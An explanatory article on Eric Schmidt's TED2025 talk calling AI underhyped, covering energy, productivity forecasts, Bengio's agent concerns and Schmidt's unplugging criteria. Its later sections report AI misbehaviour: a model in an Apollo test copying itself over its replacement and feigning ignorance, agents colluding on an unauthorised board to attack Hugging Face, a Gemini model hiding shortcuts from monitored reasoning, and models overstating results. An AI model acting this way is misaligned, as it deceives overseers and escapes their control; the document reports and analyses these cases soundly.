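# Eric Schmidt's TED2025 conversation on why AI is underhyped

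## The conversation, the people in it and its reception

On 11 April 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told an audience at TED2025 in Vancouver that artificial intelligence is underhyped. He argued that most people had encountered AI as a chatbot and so underestimated what it was becoming. TED2025 was the annual conference of TED, a non-profit that films talks and publishes them free online. Schmidt answered questions from the technologist Bilawal Sidhu for 25 minutes and 37 seconds, according to TED's *Artificial intelligence* playlist. The conference's theme was "Humanity Reimagined", with a focus on AI, and it ended the same day, as CTV News (2025) reported. The video followed in May. *The AI Revolution Is Underhyped* (2025), a blog post that reproduces TED's description, is dated 15 May.

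Much of the argument depends on a few terms. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, such as running software, rather than only answering. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence means AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can run or alter it. Schmidt often calls such models "open source", although that term strictly requires releasing more than the parameters.

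The conversation, as transcribed in Coconote's *Eric Schmidt's Insights on AI Development*, started with a 2016 Go match and then turned to why Schmidt thought AI was underhyped. He said ChatGPT had taught people to think of AI as fluent text, while newer systems could plan, and agents would eventually run all business processes. He then described the limits on growth: electricity, about which he had testified to Congress that week; training data; and the inability of current systems to apply a pattern from one field to another, as great scientists do. Sidhu brought up the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had called for a halt to agents; Schmidt preferred guardrails. The longest part, on China, covered chips, open models and a thought experiment in which a country six months behind in the race to superintelligence tries theft, then sabotage, and finally considers bombing its rival's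 data centre. Schmidt expected that problem in "probably five years". After an exchange on surveillance and proof of identity, he described his hopes for AI, including cures for disease and a tutor for every person, and said ageing societies will need all the productivity it can give them. He ended by telling listeners to use AI daily or fall behind their peers.

Sidhu introduced the word "underhyped" in a question, as a summary of Schmidt's known position, and Schmidt adopted it. The blurb for the podcast version, TED Talks Daily's *The AI revolution is underhyped*, strengthens this to "wildly underhyped" and describes systems "capable of doing even the most complex tasks on their own". Schmidt was more careful on stage, where he said that the systems of the day could not make the leaps between fields that produce new science.

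### Schmidt, Sidhu and the money

Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011, according to Fox Business' *Eric Schmidt met with boos during University of Arizona commencement speech*, and then became its executive chairman. From 2018 to 2021 he led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary federal advisory body. Goldman (2025) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt's AI Expo serves up visions of war* that in 2021 he co-founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit, to continue the commission's work, and that he chairs and mainly funds it. In the conversation he mentions in passing that he has done "a lot of military work" and still does.

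The other strong influence is Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, whom Schmidt described to Blum (2026) as his "best friend and mentor". The two wrote *The Age of AI* (2021) with the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher and *Genesis* (2024) with Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft. Kissinger also asked Schmidt and Mundie to hold unofficial talks with Chinese counterparts, which helps to explain why so much of the TED conversation is about deterrence and the outbreak of the First World War. Schmidt had also expressed optimism about agents before Vancouver. At an event for *Genesis*, he predicted an "agentic revolution" that would put a polymath at every citizen's disposal (Princeton University, 2024).

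Schmidt has a financial interest in much of what he talks about. He invested early in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and in October 2026 Fortune put his windfall from it at $20 billion. The rocket company he jokes about on stage is Relativity Space, which he took over in March 2025. He has since launched Bolt Data & Energy, which Blum describes as a developer of power and data-centre campuses in West Texas. He also led Swift Beat, a drone maker that signed a production agreement with Ukraine in July 2025. At his organisation's Washington exhibition in June 2025, he asked for "a small amount of the government's money" to go to the American drone industry, and added that many of the industry's firms were exhibiting there.

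Schmidt's interests do not make his claims false. A man who says the country is short of electricity and later builds power plants may be acting on what he believes, and investing in a forecast is some evidence of sincerity. But a sincere forecast can still be wrong, and he has an interest in both high expectations of AI, which raise the value of AI companies, and fear of China, which makes governments more willing to spend on defence. These interests matter most where a listener has only his word. Schmidt cites "a study" for a 30 percent yearly rise in productivity without naming it, reports a "consensus in the industry" on the safety of open models, and says that "legitimate people" are discussing preemption, meaning an attack to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead. For the computing needs of planning systems, he cites reports from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that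 invests in AI. Such claims need outside support before they count for much, but anyone with access to planning systems can test his remarks on how they behave.

Sidhu, who hosts TED's podcast on AI, was a friendly interviewer. On stage, Schmidt referred to "our work together at Google" and twice to earlier talks between them about oversight. Sidhu pressed him on whether open models arm America's rivals and whether policing AI might produce a surveillance state, but did not ask about Schmidt's investments or question the productivity figure.

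### AlphaGo and an earlier mistake

Sidhu first asked about a photograph from 2016, the year AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, at a stage when professionals mostly play on the third and fourth. Some commentators thought it was a mistake. DeepMind estimated that a human would have played there about once in 10,000 times. AlphaGo won the game.

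For Schmidt this was the point at which "the revolution really started", because a computer had found something that people had missed in 2,500 years of play. His account of how it did so is loose. He says the program was organised "to always maintain a greater than 50 percent chance of winning". AlphaGo had no such rule, and no rule could have kept its chances above 50 percent throughout, since it lost the fourth game. In the design that DeepMind published in *Nature* in January 2016, one neural network, trained on games between strong human players, proposed plausible moves. A second, trained on games the program had played against itself, estimated the chance of winning from a given position. A search procedure used both to explore possible continuations, returned more often to those that kept looking good, and played the move it had explored most. This amounts to maximising the chance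 of winning, whether that chance is 90 percent or 30, regardless of the margin of victory.

Schmidt also makes two smaller errors. Go has tens of millions of players, not billions, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, in which rewarded behaviour becomes more likely) is decades older than AlphaGo, which he credits with helping to invent it. His lesson still holds, because search and self-play did find a strong move that human habit had ruled out. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from every result. Schmidt later partly acknowledges this limit when he describes situations in which "the rules keep changing" as an unsolved problem.

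Schmidt came late to this enthusiasm. *Alphabet's Eric Schmidt* (Hackett, 2017) reports that in February 2017 he told a security conference in San Francisco that "I was proven completely wrong" about AI during his years in charge of Google. He had thought that machine learning would not scale and would stay a tool for narrow tasks. He gave a different turning point then, a 2012 experiment in which a Google network learned to recognise cats in YouTube thumbnails. Eleven months after Lee's defeat, he still thought general AI was decades away, and he dismissed apocalyptic scenarios as questions "we're not facing right now". By 2025 he was saying that in about five years a contest over superintelligence might tempt states to bomb data centres.

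That history fits the thesis of the talk, because Schmidt knew the field as well as anyone and still guessed too low. It is also a reason not to rely on his current guesses, since his knowledge did not make him a reliable forecaster the first time.

### The week's other speakers

Schmidt called AI underhyped at a conference where it was already widely discussed. "It seems that all anyone can talk about is AI," Sidhu told him, and Axios' *AI is already everywhere* (2025) reported that the subject came up even in sessions on infant care and poetry. Axios listed Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, among the proponents. It listed Bengio among the critics, along with the journalist Carole Cadwalladr, whose talk described a "digital coup", and Tristan Harris, a former Google designer who campaigns against the harms of technology. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave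 a 47-minute live interview.

Schmidt only partly agreed with either side. He called Bengio's worries "very legitimate" but rejected his remedy. He shares Luckey's interest in military AI, but Luckey presented AI weapons as a way to prevent a world war, while Schmidt described how competition over AI might start one. The speakers that week mostly disagreed about whether AI is safe and who controls it, and hardly any of them argued that it would have little effect. Schmidt aimed his claim that AI is underhyped at the public outside the hall, and perhaps at economists, who he said have no models for the growth he expects.

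### Reception

Goldman, writing in Fortune in June 2025, called it a "highly-publicized TED talk" and highlighted the argument that societies short of working-age people should welcome AI, and the "dire warning" about a race for dominance. The summary omitted the shift from chat to planning, which is Schmidt's reason for calling AI "underhyped". The bombing scenario was the most widely repeated part. Schmidt used it again in his keynote at the Washington exhibition, while protesters outside chanted "No tech for genocide". *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper he co-wrote that March, had already described the scenario before he spoke in Vancouver.

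The evidence of the talk's popularity is mixed. TED puts it first in its AI playlist, ahead of Harris, Altman and Cadwalladr, but an editor chooses the playlist, so this is little evidence of viewing figures. Brainz Magazine's *Most Popular TED Talks of 2025 (Official Order)* ranks Cadwalladr first, Luckey fourth and Bengio eighth, and leaves Schmidt out of its ten. It also omits Altman's interview, so it may cover only solo talks. The list is a third party's and gives no view counts.

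Schmidt met a much less friendly audience on 15 May 2026, when he gave the commencement address at the University of Arizona to about 10,000 graduates (Hollingsworth and Gecker, 2026, *The sound of graduating from college in the AI summer of 2026*). When he said that AI would touch every profession and every relationship, the booing grew. He replied that he could hear them, called their fears rational, and urged them to help shape the technology. Olivia Malone, a graduate on her way to law school, said the speech felt like "the longest Gemini ad ever", after years in which the university had discouraged students from using AI and penalised them for it.

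Students had grievances besides AI. Some student groups had objected to the invitation because of a former partner's lawsuit alleging sexual assault, which Schmidt denies. Others shouted about his name appearing in the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which does not in itself imply wrongdoing. The university defended the invitation by pointing to his part in Google's rise and his scientific philanthropy. Still, the booing cannot have been mainly about him. Michigan Public's *Advice for 2026 commencement speakers* (2026) describes graduates in Florida and Tennessee jeering a property executive and a record executive a week earlier, as soon as each brought up AI.

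Other technology chiefs changed what they said about AI and jobs that summer. 장 (2026), in the Korean trade report *"AI가 일자리 없앤다더니"*, writes that Altman admitted his industry had been largely right about the technology and quite wrong about its social and economic effects. In the same report, the economist David Autor offered two explanations for the change: the labour market was not collapsing as fast as executives had expected, and it is bad business to say that your product will wreck the economy.

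Schmidt has been less consistent. *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt worked 60-hour weeks* (Fore, 2026) reported in October 2026 that he thought AI could eliminate thousands of jobs held by "glue people", the staff who coordinate everyone else. Weeks later, after US elections had shown public anger at AI and its data centres, he complained to Axios that "our industry does a terrible job of marketing our benefits" and dwells on the negatives.

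TechRadar disagreed in *'Our industry does a terrible job of marketing our benefits'*, arguing that millions of people have used these products and can appreciate them while disliking what comes with them. Polling supports this view. Hollingsworth and Gecker cite a Gallup survey in which about half of Americans aged 14 to 29 used AI daily or weekly, yet anger at it had risen over the year and hope had fallen. In a Quinnipiac University poll from March 2026, the youngest adults were the most familiar with AI and the most pessimistic about it, and 81 percent of them expected it to reduce job opportunities. Only 5 percent of Americans in that poll thought the people and organisations leading AI development represented their interests, and better advertising seems unlikely to change that.

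## The claim that AI's abilities and economic effects are underestimated

Schmidt thought most people still judged AI by ChatGPT, and he based his case on what had changed since. He said reinforcement learning had given AI systems the ability to plan. His examples were OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, two models that work through a problem before answering, and "deep research" tools, which take about 15 minutes to write a long report. He was using one of these tools to learn about rockets. He expected companies to go on to use an AI agent for each task, with each agent's output becoming the next one's input, until computers were "running all business processes". He predicted that this would bring faster economic growth than any in history.

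Two days before the talk, Schmidt had told Congress that "the AI revolution is underhyped", according to the official record, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Converting Energy into Intelligence* (2025). He also predicted that within a year the industry would build AI mathematicians as good as top graduate students, which he did not mention in the talk.

Anyone who uses a reasoning model can check Schmidt's claim about planning. A company run by agents requires much more, including reliability, access to the company's systems and managers willing to hand over control. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, predicted in an essay on reasoning models that agents able to operate a computer reliably would arrive significantly later than good reasoning. In March 2026 Schmidt described a "San Francisco consensus" among his friends in the industry that agents would take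 over everything that year, according to a transcript from The Singju Post (2026). By October his own estimate was more modest. He told an interviewer that a company of 10,000 people probably has "a couple of thousand people who you don't need", as Fore reported. His evidence was that a friend had laid off a fifth of his workforce.

### How a language model comes to plan

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs reasoning tests for AI, describes the newer models as running this loop for much longer. The early ChatGPT went more or less straight to its answer, while a reasoning model first writes out its working, often thousands of tokens long. In that text it can note a partial result, test it, abandon it and try another approach.

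Reinforcement learning makes the scratchpad useful. Developers give the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics exercises or code with tests, and the model attempts each one many times. Correct answers earn a reward, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make similar working more likely. Developers don't need to write a rule telling the model to check its steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025) describes one version trained this way without first being shown worked examples. The model's score on an American high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent, and its working grew longer as it learned to go back over earlier steps. Schmidt was describing this behaviour when he said that the models go "forward and back, forward and back".

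Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question, rather than to train. Schmidt described it as learning while planning, which is misleading because models such as o3 and R1 accumulate text as they work, but their parameters stay the same.

Reasoning models need more computation because they write out long working before they answer. A model that writes 10,000 tokens to reach a 100-token answer generates about a hundred times as much text as one that answers at once. VentureBeat reported a demonstration by the chipmaker Nvidia in which a reasoning model used nearly 9,000 tokens and got a problem right, while a traditional model got it wrong. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2025 that the industry needed "easily 100 times more" computation than it had expected a year before. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Nvidia's revenue would benefit from this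 demand.

Huang reached his figure of 100 times by multiplying ten times as many tokens by ten times the speed, since users will not wait ten times as long. PYMNTS's *Why the Next Stage of AI Needs A Lot More Computing Power* quotes him on the speed. But the extra speed requires faster hardware, not more computation in each answer. Schmidt's range of 100 to 1,000 times, which he took from Andreessen Horowitz, is best read as a rough guide to hard problems, because simple questions need far less computation.

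### Electricity

Schmidt told the TED audience that America needed another 90 gigawatts of power. At the congressional hearing, he had said 29 gigawatts by 2027 and 67 more by 2030, a total of 96. *Ex-Google CEO says superintelligence is tech's holy grail* (Smith, 2025) reports that he was saying 92 by July. In March 2026, he remembered 92 as the figure from his testimony. These differences are minor. The official record also quotes him as saying that data centres would go from 3 to "99 percent" of electricity generation, almost certainly an error for 9.

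A more serious problem is Schmidt's claim in his prepared statement, *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2025), that future computation might require "100x more energy". A hundred times what American data centres used in 2024 would be more than four times the country's total electricity consumption. He seems to have applied the multiple for computation to energy, although chips do more work per unit of electricity with each generation.

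Ninety gigawatts is still an enormous amount, close to the combined capacity of all the nuclear reactors now operating in the United States. Later forecasts support a number of that size. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) used shipments of servers and chips to estimate that data centres' share of US electricity use would rise from 4.7 percent in 2024 to 11.8 percent in 2030, with a range of 9.5 to 15.3 percent for 2030. Data centres use only about half the grid capacity they reserve, so the central estimate implies 148 gigawatts of connections in 2030, about 104 more than in 2024. Average consumption would rise by only about 52 gigawatts. Schmidt did not say whether he meant connections or average consumption, but the 90 nuclear plants in his comparison, which run almost constantly, would supply much more than the projected rise in average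 consumption.

Other forecasters have raised their numbers since he spoke. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) forecasts 118 gigawatts of installed capacity in 2030, 52 percent more than it forecast seven months earlier. S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) projects that grid demand from data centres, including cryptocurrency mining, will rise from 64.4 gigawatts in 2025 to 183.2 in 2030. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, projects that data centres will use 9 to 17 percent of US electricity by 2030. Some of this growth may never happen. BloombergNEF found that companies that had never built a data centre had announced 52 of the 100 largest projects.

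Schmidt also said in July 2025 that "AI's natural limit is electricity, not chips". BloombergNEF's figures support this too. It thinks energy constraints will leave American data-centre capacity 63 gigawatts below what expected chip sales imply by 2033. In a March 2026 article for Fortune, Schmidt wrote that only about 5 gigawatts of generation was under construction for the 16 gigawatts of data centres due that year. He wanted companies to build data centres next to their own power sources, which is what his company, Bolt, does. BloombergNEF, which has no such business interest, also expects data centres to rely heavily on on-site gas plants, since the grid has never connected more than about 10 gigawatts of data centres in a year.

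Schmidt rejected the common objection that better algorithms will reduce the need for power. He cited an old industry joke, "Grove giveth, Gates taketh away", which refers to Intel making faster chips under Andy Grove and Bill Gates's Microsoft writing software that used up the gain. Economists call the general pattern the Jevons paradox, in which people find so many new uses for a cheaper resource that total consumption rises. The rising forecasts suggest but do not confirm that this is happening with AI.

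### Data and invention

Schmidt addressed the second limit briefly, saying that the industry had run out of data but could easily generate more. AI systems produce this synthetic data to train other AI systems. One method is to have a model solve many problems, keep the solutions that pass a check, and train the next model on them. Epoch AI describes laboratories training reasoning models on the written reasoning of earlier ones. The check is essential because models trained repeatedly on unfiltered output lose the rarer parts of what they had learned and eventually produce nonsense, as Shumailov and colleagues showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024).

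"Easily" is therefore true only of some subjects. In his written testimony, Schmidt himself singled out mathematics and programming as the fields in which AI could train on its own output, because a computer can check a proof or run a program. Biology needs experiments. In March 2026 he gave the example of a start-up where a programmer writes a specification and a test at seven in the evening, goes to bed, and finds the finished software in the morning. Schmidt said this works "if you can define the evaluation function".

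He was least sure about the third limit, applying tools from one field to another. He said, "Today, our systems cannot do that." He called the difficulty "non-stationarity of objectives", meaning goals that change over time. That is a different problem from seeing an analogy. Mathematicians' goals stay fixed while they work on a proof, and mathematics is where AI made its most striking discoveries in 2026.

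The closest match to Schmidt's description came in May. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, 2026) reported that an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős's best arrangement was a square grid. The model used algebraic number theory, the study of number systems larger than the ordinary integers, to construct arrangements with far more such pairs. The result shows that AI can now use tools from one field to settle a question in another, although the model extended an existing connection, since Erdős's grid already relied on some number theory.

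Two other results are weaker evidence on this point. The Jacobian conjecture held that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever a certain measure of its local stretching is constant and not zero. In July a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable model showed that this is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao (2026) noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is very quick to verify and that brute force was highly unlikely to find it. It was probably not found by blind search, then, but the formula alone is not enough to tell whether finding it took an idea borrowed from another field. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, on how sharply waves can focus, a result OpenAI (2026) described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture,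 on how little room it takes to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had worked out the link between the two conjectures years before, so that link is not an example of AI making the kind of leap Schmidt had in mind.

People had posed all three problems decades earlier. Schmidt said in March 2026 that an open-ended instruction to go and discover things "doesn't work yet", and a test by Epoch AI that October gives his claim some support. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. Success was measurable, as it is in mathematics, but testing each idea took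 a slow and costly experiment, whereas a model can test a step in a proof almost for free.

### Thirty percent a year

Schmidt's boldest number was the 30 percent yearly rise in productivity, which he said depended on "a lot of assumptions". He didn't name the study behind it, but it may be GATE, an economic model that Epoch AI released in March 2025, weeks before the talk. In GATE, investment in computing automates more tasks, which raises output, which pays for more computing, and growth can reach roughly 30 percent a year when automation spreads quickly. Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) had already used 30 percent a year as the threshold for "explosive" growth. Both works concern total output rather than productivity, and explore what would happen if AI could do most human work. Schmidt mentioned the assumptions but didn't say how much the number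 depends on them. The news site Decrypt misreported the rate as 30 percent per day, which would double output about every three days.

Growth of 30 percent a year is far above the 2 percent that is normal for a rich country. It doubles output in about 2.6 years and multiplies it by about 14 in ten, compared with 1.2 in ten years at the normal rate.

Schmidt said that economists "have no models" for this, but *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, 2017) works out conditions under which automation would make growth explode and explains why it might not. When machines make some things very cheap, people spend more on whatever machines cannot yet provide, and progress in providing those things limits how fast the whole economy grows.

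Economists have estimated much smaller effects. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) calculates that companies would profitably automate about 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years and save about 14 percent of the cost of each. Multiplying these figures gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.7 percent over the whole decade. Economists at Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that AI could raise annual productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points. Both estimates predate the models Schmidt was talking about, and Acemoglu's relied on early experiments with chatbots and similar tools. Schmidt could fairly say that the economists were judging AI by ChatGPT, but his figure is still 20 times Goldman's.

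AI's economic effect should appear first in programming, because AI is good at it and programmers adopted AI early. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each proposed doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. But Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent and software releases by only 30 percent, as MIT Sloan (2026) reported in *AI boosts worker productivity*. Downloads did not rise to match. Aghion and his co-authors described this bottleneck, in which people still have to decide what to build, review it and find customers. The 30 percent is also a one-time increase that would have to recur every year to match Schmidt's figure.

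In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey (2026) found that only 37 percent of the firms it surveyed reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share no higher than before. New technologies often pay off only after companies have reorganised around them, so a surge could still come later. Schmidt himself gave a reason to doubt a surge of 30 percent a year. He joked that AI would not abolish lawyers, who would "just have more sophisticated lawsuits". If both sides in every dispute use AI to do more work, the extra work produces very little value.

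### Whether the technology for tutors already works

Schmidt asked why everyone did not already have a tutor in their own language. He said that "the technology works", so the only possible explanation was the lack of a good economic argument. Three randomised trials from 2026 suggest that this explanation is wrong.

The best result comes from Sierra Leone, where teachers led eight weeks of lessons with Google's Gemini tutor. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reported that mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress there. The stronger students gained most. Google was testing its own product. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found that in 18 Tennessee middle schools, Khan Academy's online exercises produced similarly small gains with or without an AI tutor, which students seldom used.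 *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared sections of the same course at an American university and found that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

An AI tutor that explains fractions correctly works in Schmidt's sense, but whether a child learns from it depends on whether the child uses it and still makes the effort to think. The teachers may explain the results in Sierra Leone, and a plan to give everyone a tutor through software alone would not include them.

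### The sceptics

Four days after the talk, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity as a normal technology too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They distinguished between progress in AI methods, the building of useful products, and adoption, which is limited by how fast organisations, laws and habits change. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI's economic effects to take decades as well, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and they warned that test scores are a poor guide to usefulness in a real job.

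The argument about adoption has held up well so far. It fits McKinsey's profit figures, the gap between code written and software released, and the unused tutors in Tennessee. Their scepticism about how far AI could surpass people looks weaker after a year in which AI settled problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Those results are advances in methods, however, and don't show how quickly a hospital or an insurer will change.

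Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, doubts the abilities themselves. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he argued that neural networks are good at recognizing patterns roughly but unreliable at reasoning, especially on cases unlike their training data, and that making them bigger would not fix this. He recommended combining them with symbolic software, which follows explicit rules. The stall he predicted has not happened, and the Erdős disproof is hard to explain as a rough match to old examples. His complaint about reliability has held up better, as the overstated write-ups in Epoch AI's test show. Mathematicians also now check many AI proofs with the kind of symbolic software he recommended.

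Investors have a different reason to call AI overhyped. *AI's double bubble trouble* (Thornhill, 2025) reported warnings from the International Monetary Fund, the Bank of England and several large banks that technology share valuations were nearing those of the dotcom boom. It also cited an estimate that about a third of AI investment goes into short-lived equipment such as chips, whose useful life at the frontier is about three years. A data centre full of old chips may not serve later generations the way a railway built in a bubble can. AI could be more capable than the public thinks even if AI companies' shares are overpriced.

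Schmidt repeated that AI was "underhyped, not overhyped" when he spoke with Thornhill at the Sifted Summit, a start-up conference, on 8 October 2025 (date from Coulter, 2025, *Ex-Google CEO tells UK founders*). He said he looked forward to "being proven correct in five or ten years". He also said that "bubbles are great" because they direct money into new technology and infrastructure.

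## Whether to halt AI agents or set limits on them

Three days before Schmidt spoke, Yoshua Bengio argued on the same stage that the greatest danger in AI is agency, the ability to plan and act to achieve goals. Bengio won the 2018 Turing Award for research that today's AI builds on. In *Transcript of The Catastrophic Risks of AI*, Bengio (2025) said planning was the main ability AI still lacked, but AI was getting better at it fast. He cited a study by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, which found that the length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months.

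He also cited evidence that models already deceive people. In an experiment by Apollo Research, a safety group, a model read in its files that a new version would replace it. It planned to replace the new version with a copy of itself, ran the command, and pretended not to know what had happened when asked. Apollo had staged the situation, and in many of its tests it told models to pursue their assigned goal at all costs. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, a similar talk published two weeks later, Bengio (2025) acknowledged that these were controlled experiments and that the models were "not really escaping". He worries that almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid shutdown, because it cannot achieve the goal after being switched off or retrained.

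Bengio's alternative is an AI that explains the world and has no goals in it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "Scientist AI" and divides it into two parts. The first produces competing theories to explain the data and estimates how likely each is. The second uses those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. Bengio illustrates the difference from current models with a job candidate who says "I agree with you". A language model learns to produce such sentences, whereas a Scientist AI would record only that the candidate said it, then consider whether the candidate meant it or just wanted the job.

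Such a system could check the work of ordinary agents. The agent would propose an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and software would block it if the probability exceeded a limit people had set. The paper is a research plan and leaves some hard problems open. Someone has to define harm and choose the limit. A dangerous plan can consist of steps that each look harmless. And anyone could turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answers.

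### Whether Bengio asked for a halt

Sidhu overstated Bengio's position when telling Schmidt that Bengio wanted laboratories to "halt the development of agentic AI systems". InspiringApps' *Top AI TED Talks From the 2025 Conference* (2025) quotes Bengio's request as "Slow down on giving AI agency" and his call to "invest massively" in safety research. The paper recommends guardrails in case society builds highly capable agents anyway. In the second talk, Bengio called it "very unlikely" that anyone would stop the growth of AI's capabilities, and he hoped his system could become a building block for safe agents.

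Sidhu had some grounds for the word. Bengio was a leading signatory of the 2023 letter that asked laboratories to wait six months before building their next models. His paper also invokes the precautionary principle, under which developers would assess a possibly catastrophic risk before taking it. Developers who applied it strictly would hold back their most general agents until they had a guardrail they could trust.

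Schmidt called Bengio's concerns legitimate, but replied that "stopping things in a globally competitive market doesn't really work". He wanted guardrails instead, and the audience applauded. Bengio had also proposed a guardrail, in more detail, so the two men were closer than the exchange suggested. They differed on whether to slow down while the guardrails are missing, and on how the guardrails should work. Bengio wants a system with no goals of its own to check each action before an agent takes it, because a monitor that is itself an agent might lie. "We can't have the prison guard be deceptive," he said in the second talk. Schmidt would let agents work, watch them, and switch them off if they crossed certain lines.

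### When Schmidt would pull the plug

Schmidt asked the audience to imagine being agents that talk to each other in English until one decides that an invented computer language would be more efficient. "The correct answer is unplug you," he said, because nobody watching would know what the agents were doing. He listed three other situations in which to "metaphorically" pull the plug: recursive self-improvement that people cannot control, direct access to weapons, and systems copying themselves elsewhere without permission. He attributed these criteria to "the industry" but named no company that had adopted them.

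Schmidt had been making the argument for about a year. In a May 2024 interview with Noema magazine, he suggested unplugging agents that developed a language people could not understand. That December he told ABC News that the dangerous point comes when people tell a computer to "Learn everything and do everything". Fortune (2024) reported his position that someone needs to be ready and able to shut such systems down.

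The older remarks still circulate as news. Dnevnik.ba's *Bivši šef Google* (2026), a Bosnian report from September 2026, opens with Schmidt's advice to unplug AI, but the quotations closely match what he said in 2024. His interview the following month with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, is a better guide to his recent views. Fore's account and InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінить усе* (2026) concentrate on jobs, competition and Europe's regulations, which Schmidt considers too strict, and do not mention unplugging. InternetUA also gives a forecast of AGI in five to ten years.

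Schmidt's criteria are useful only if someone notices when a system meets one of them, has the authority to act, and can still switch the system off. He said little about any of this at TED2025.

### Private languages and hidden reasoning

The first criterion was partly tested in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation would score them, rather than to steal the answers.

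Schmidt's rule concerns the language agents use, but to apply it, people must first know where the agents are talking. The agents METR investigated were not supposed to have a way to talk to each other. METR counted the participants and inferred their motive only after the break-in, when it was too late to prevent it by unplugging them.

Readable English is not enough either, because a model can leave things out. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written working. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. The penalty had taught the model not to mention shortcuts, and may also have taught it to avoid some.

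A person reading that model's reasoning would have found ordinary English and fewer signs of trouble. Google cites the case to explain why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. That policy helps to keep the reasoning informative, but it depends on every developer following it, including those who would prefer a model that looks well behaved. Schmidt's "core requirement" that people be able to observe agents therefore has to cover what the agents do, such as the files they change and the computers they contact, as well as what they write.

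### Self-improvement

Schmidt told the TED audience that recursive self-improvement is when "the computer is off learning, and you don't know what it's learning". The term usually means AI improving its successors, with each improvement speeding up the next. The difference affects whether anyone has crossed his line, because AI can speed up research while people still choose the experiments and read the results.

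By late 2026 that acceleration was under way. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Five days later, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic (2026) said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which counts either an observed or an expected speed-up. Anthropic said it had relied on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

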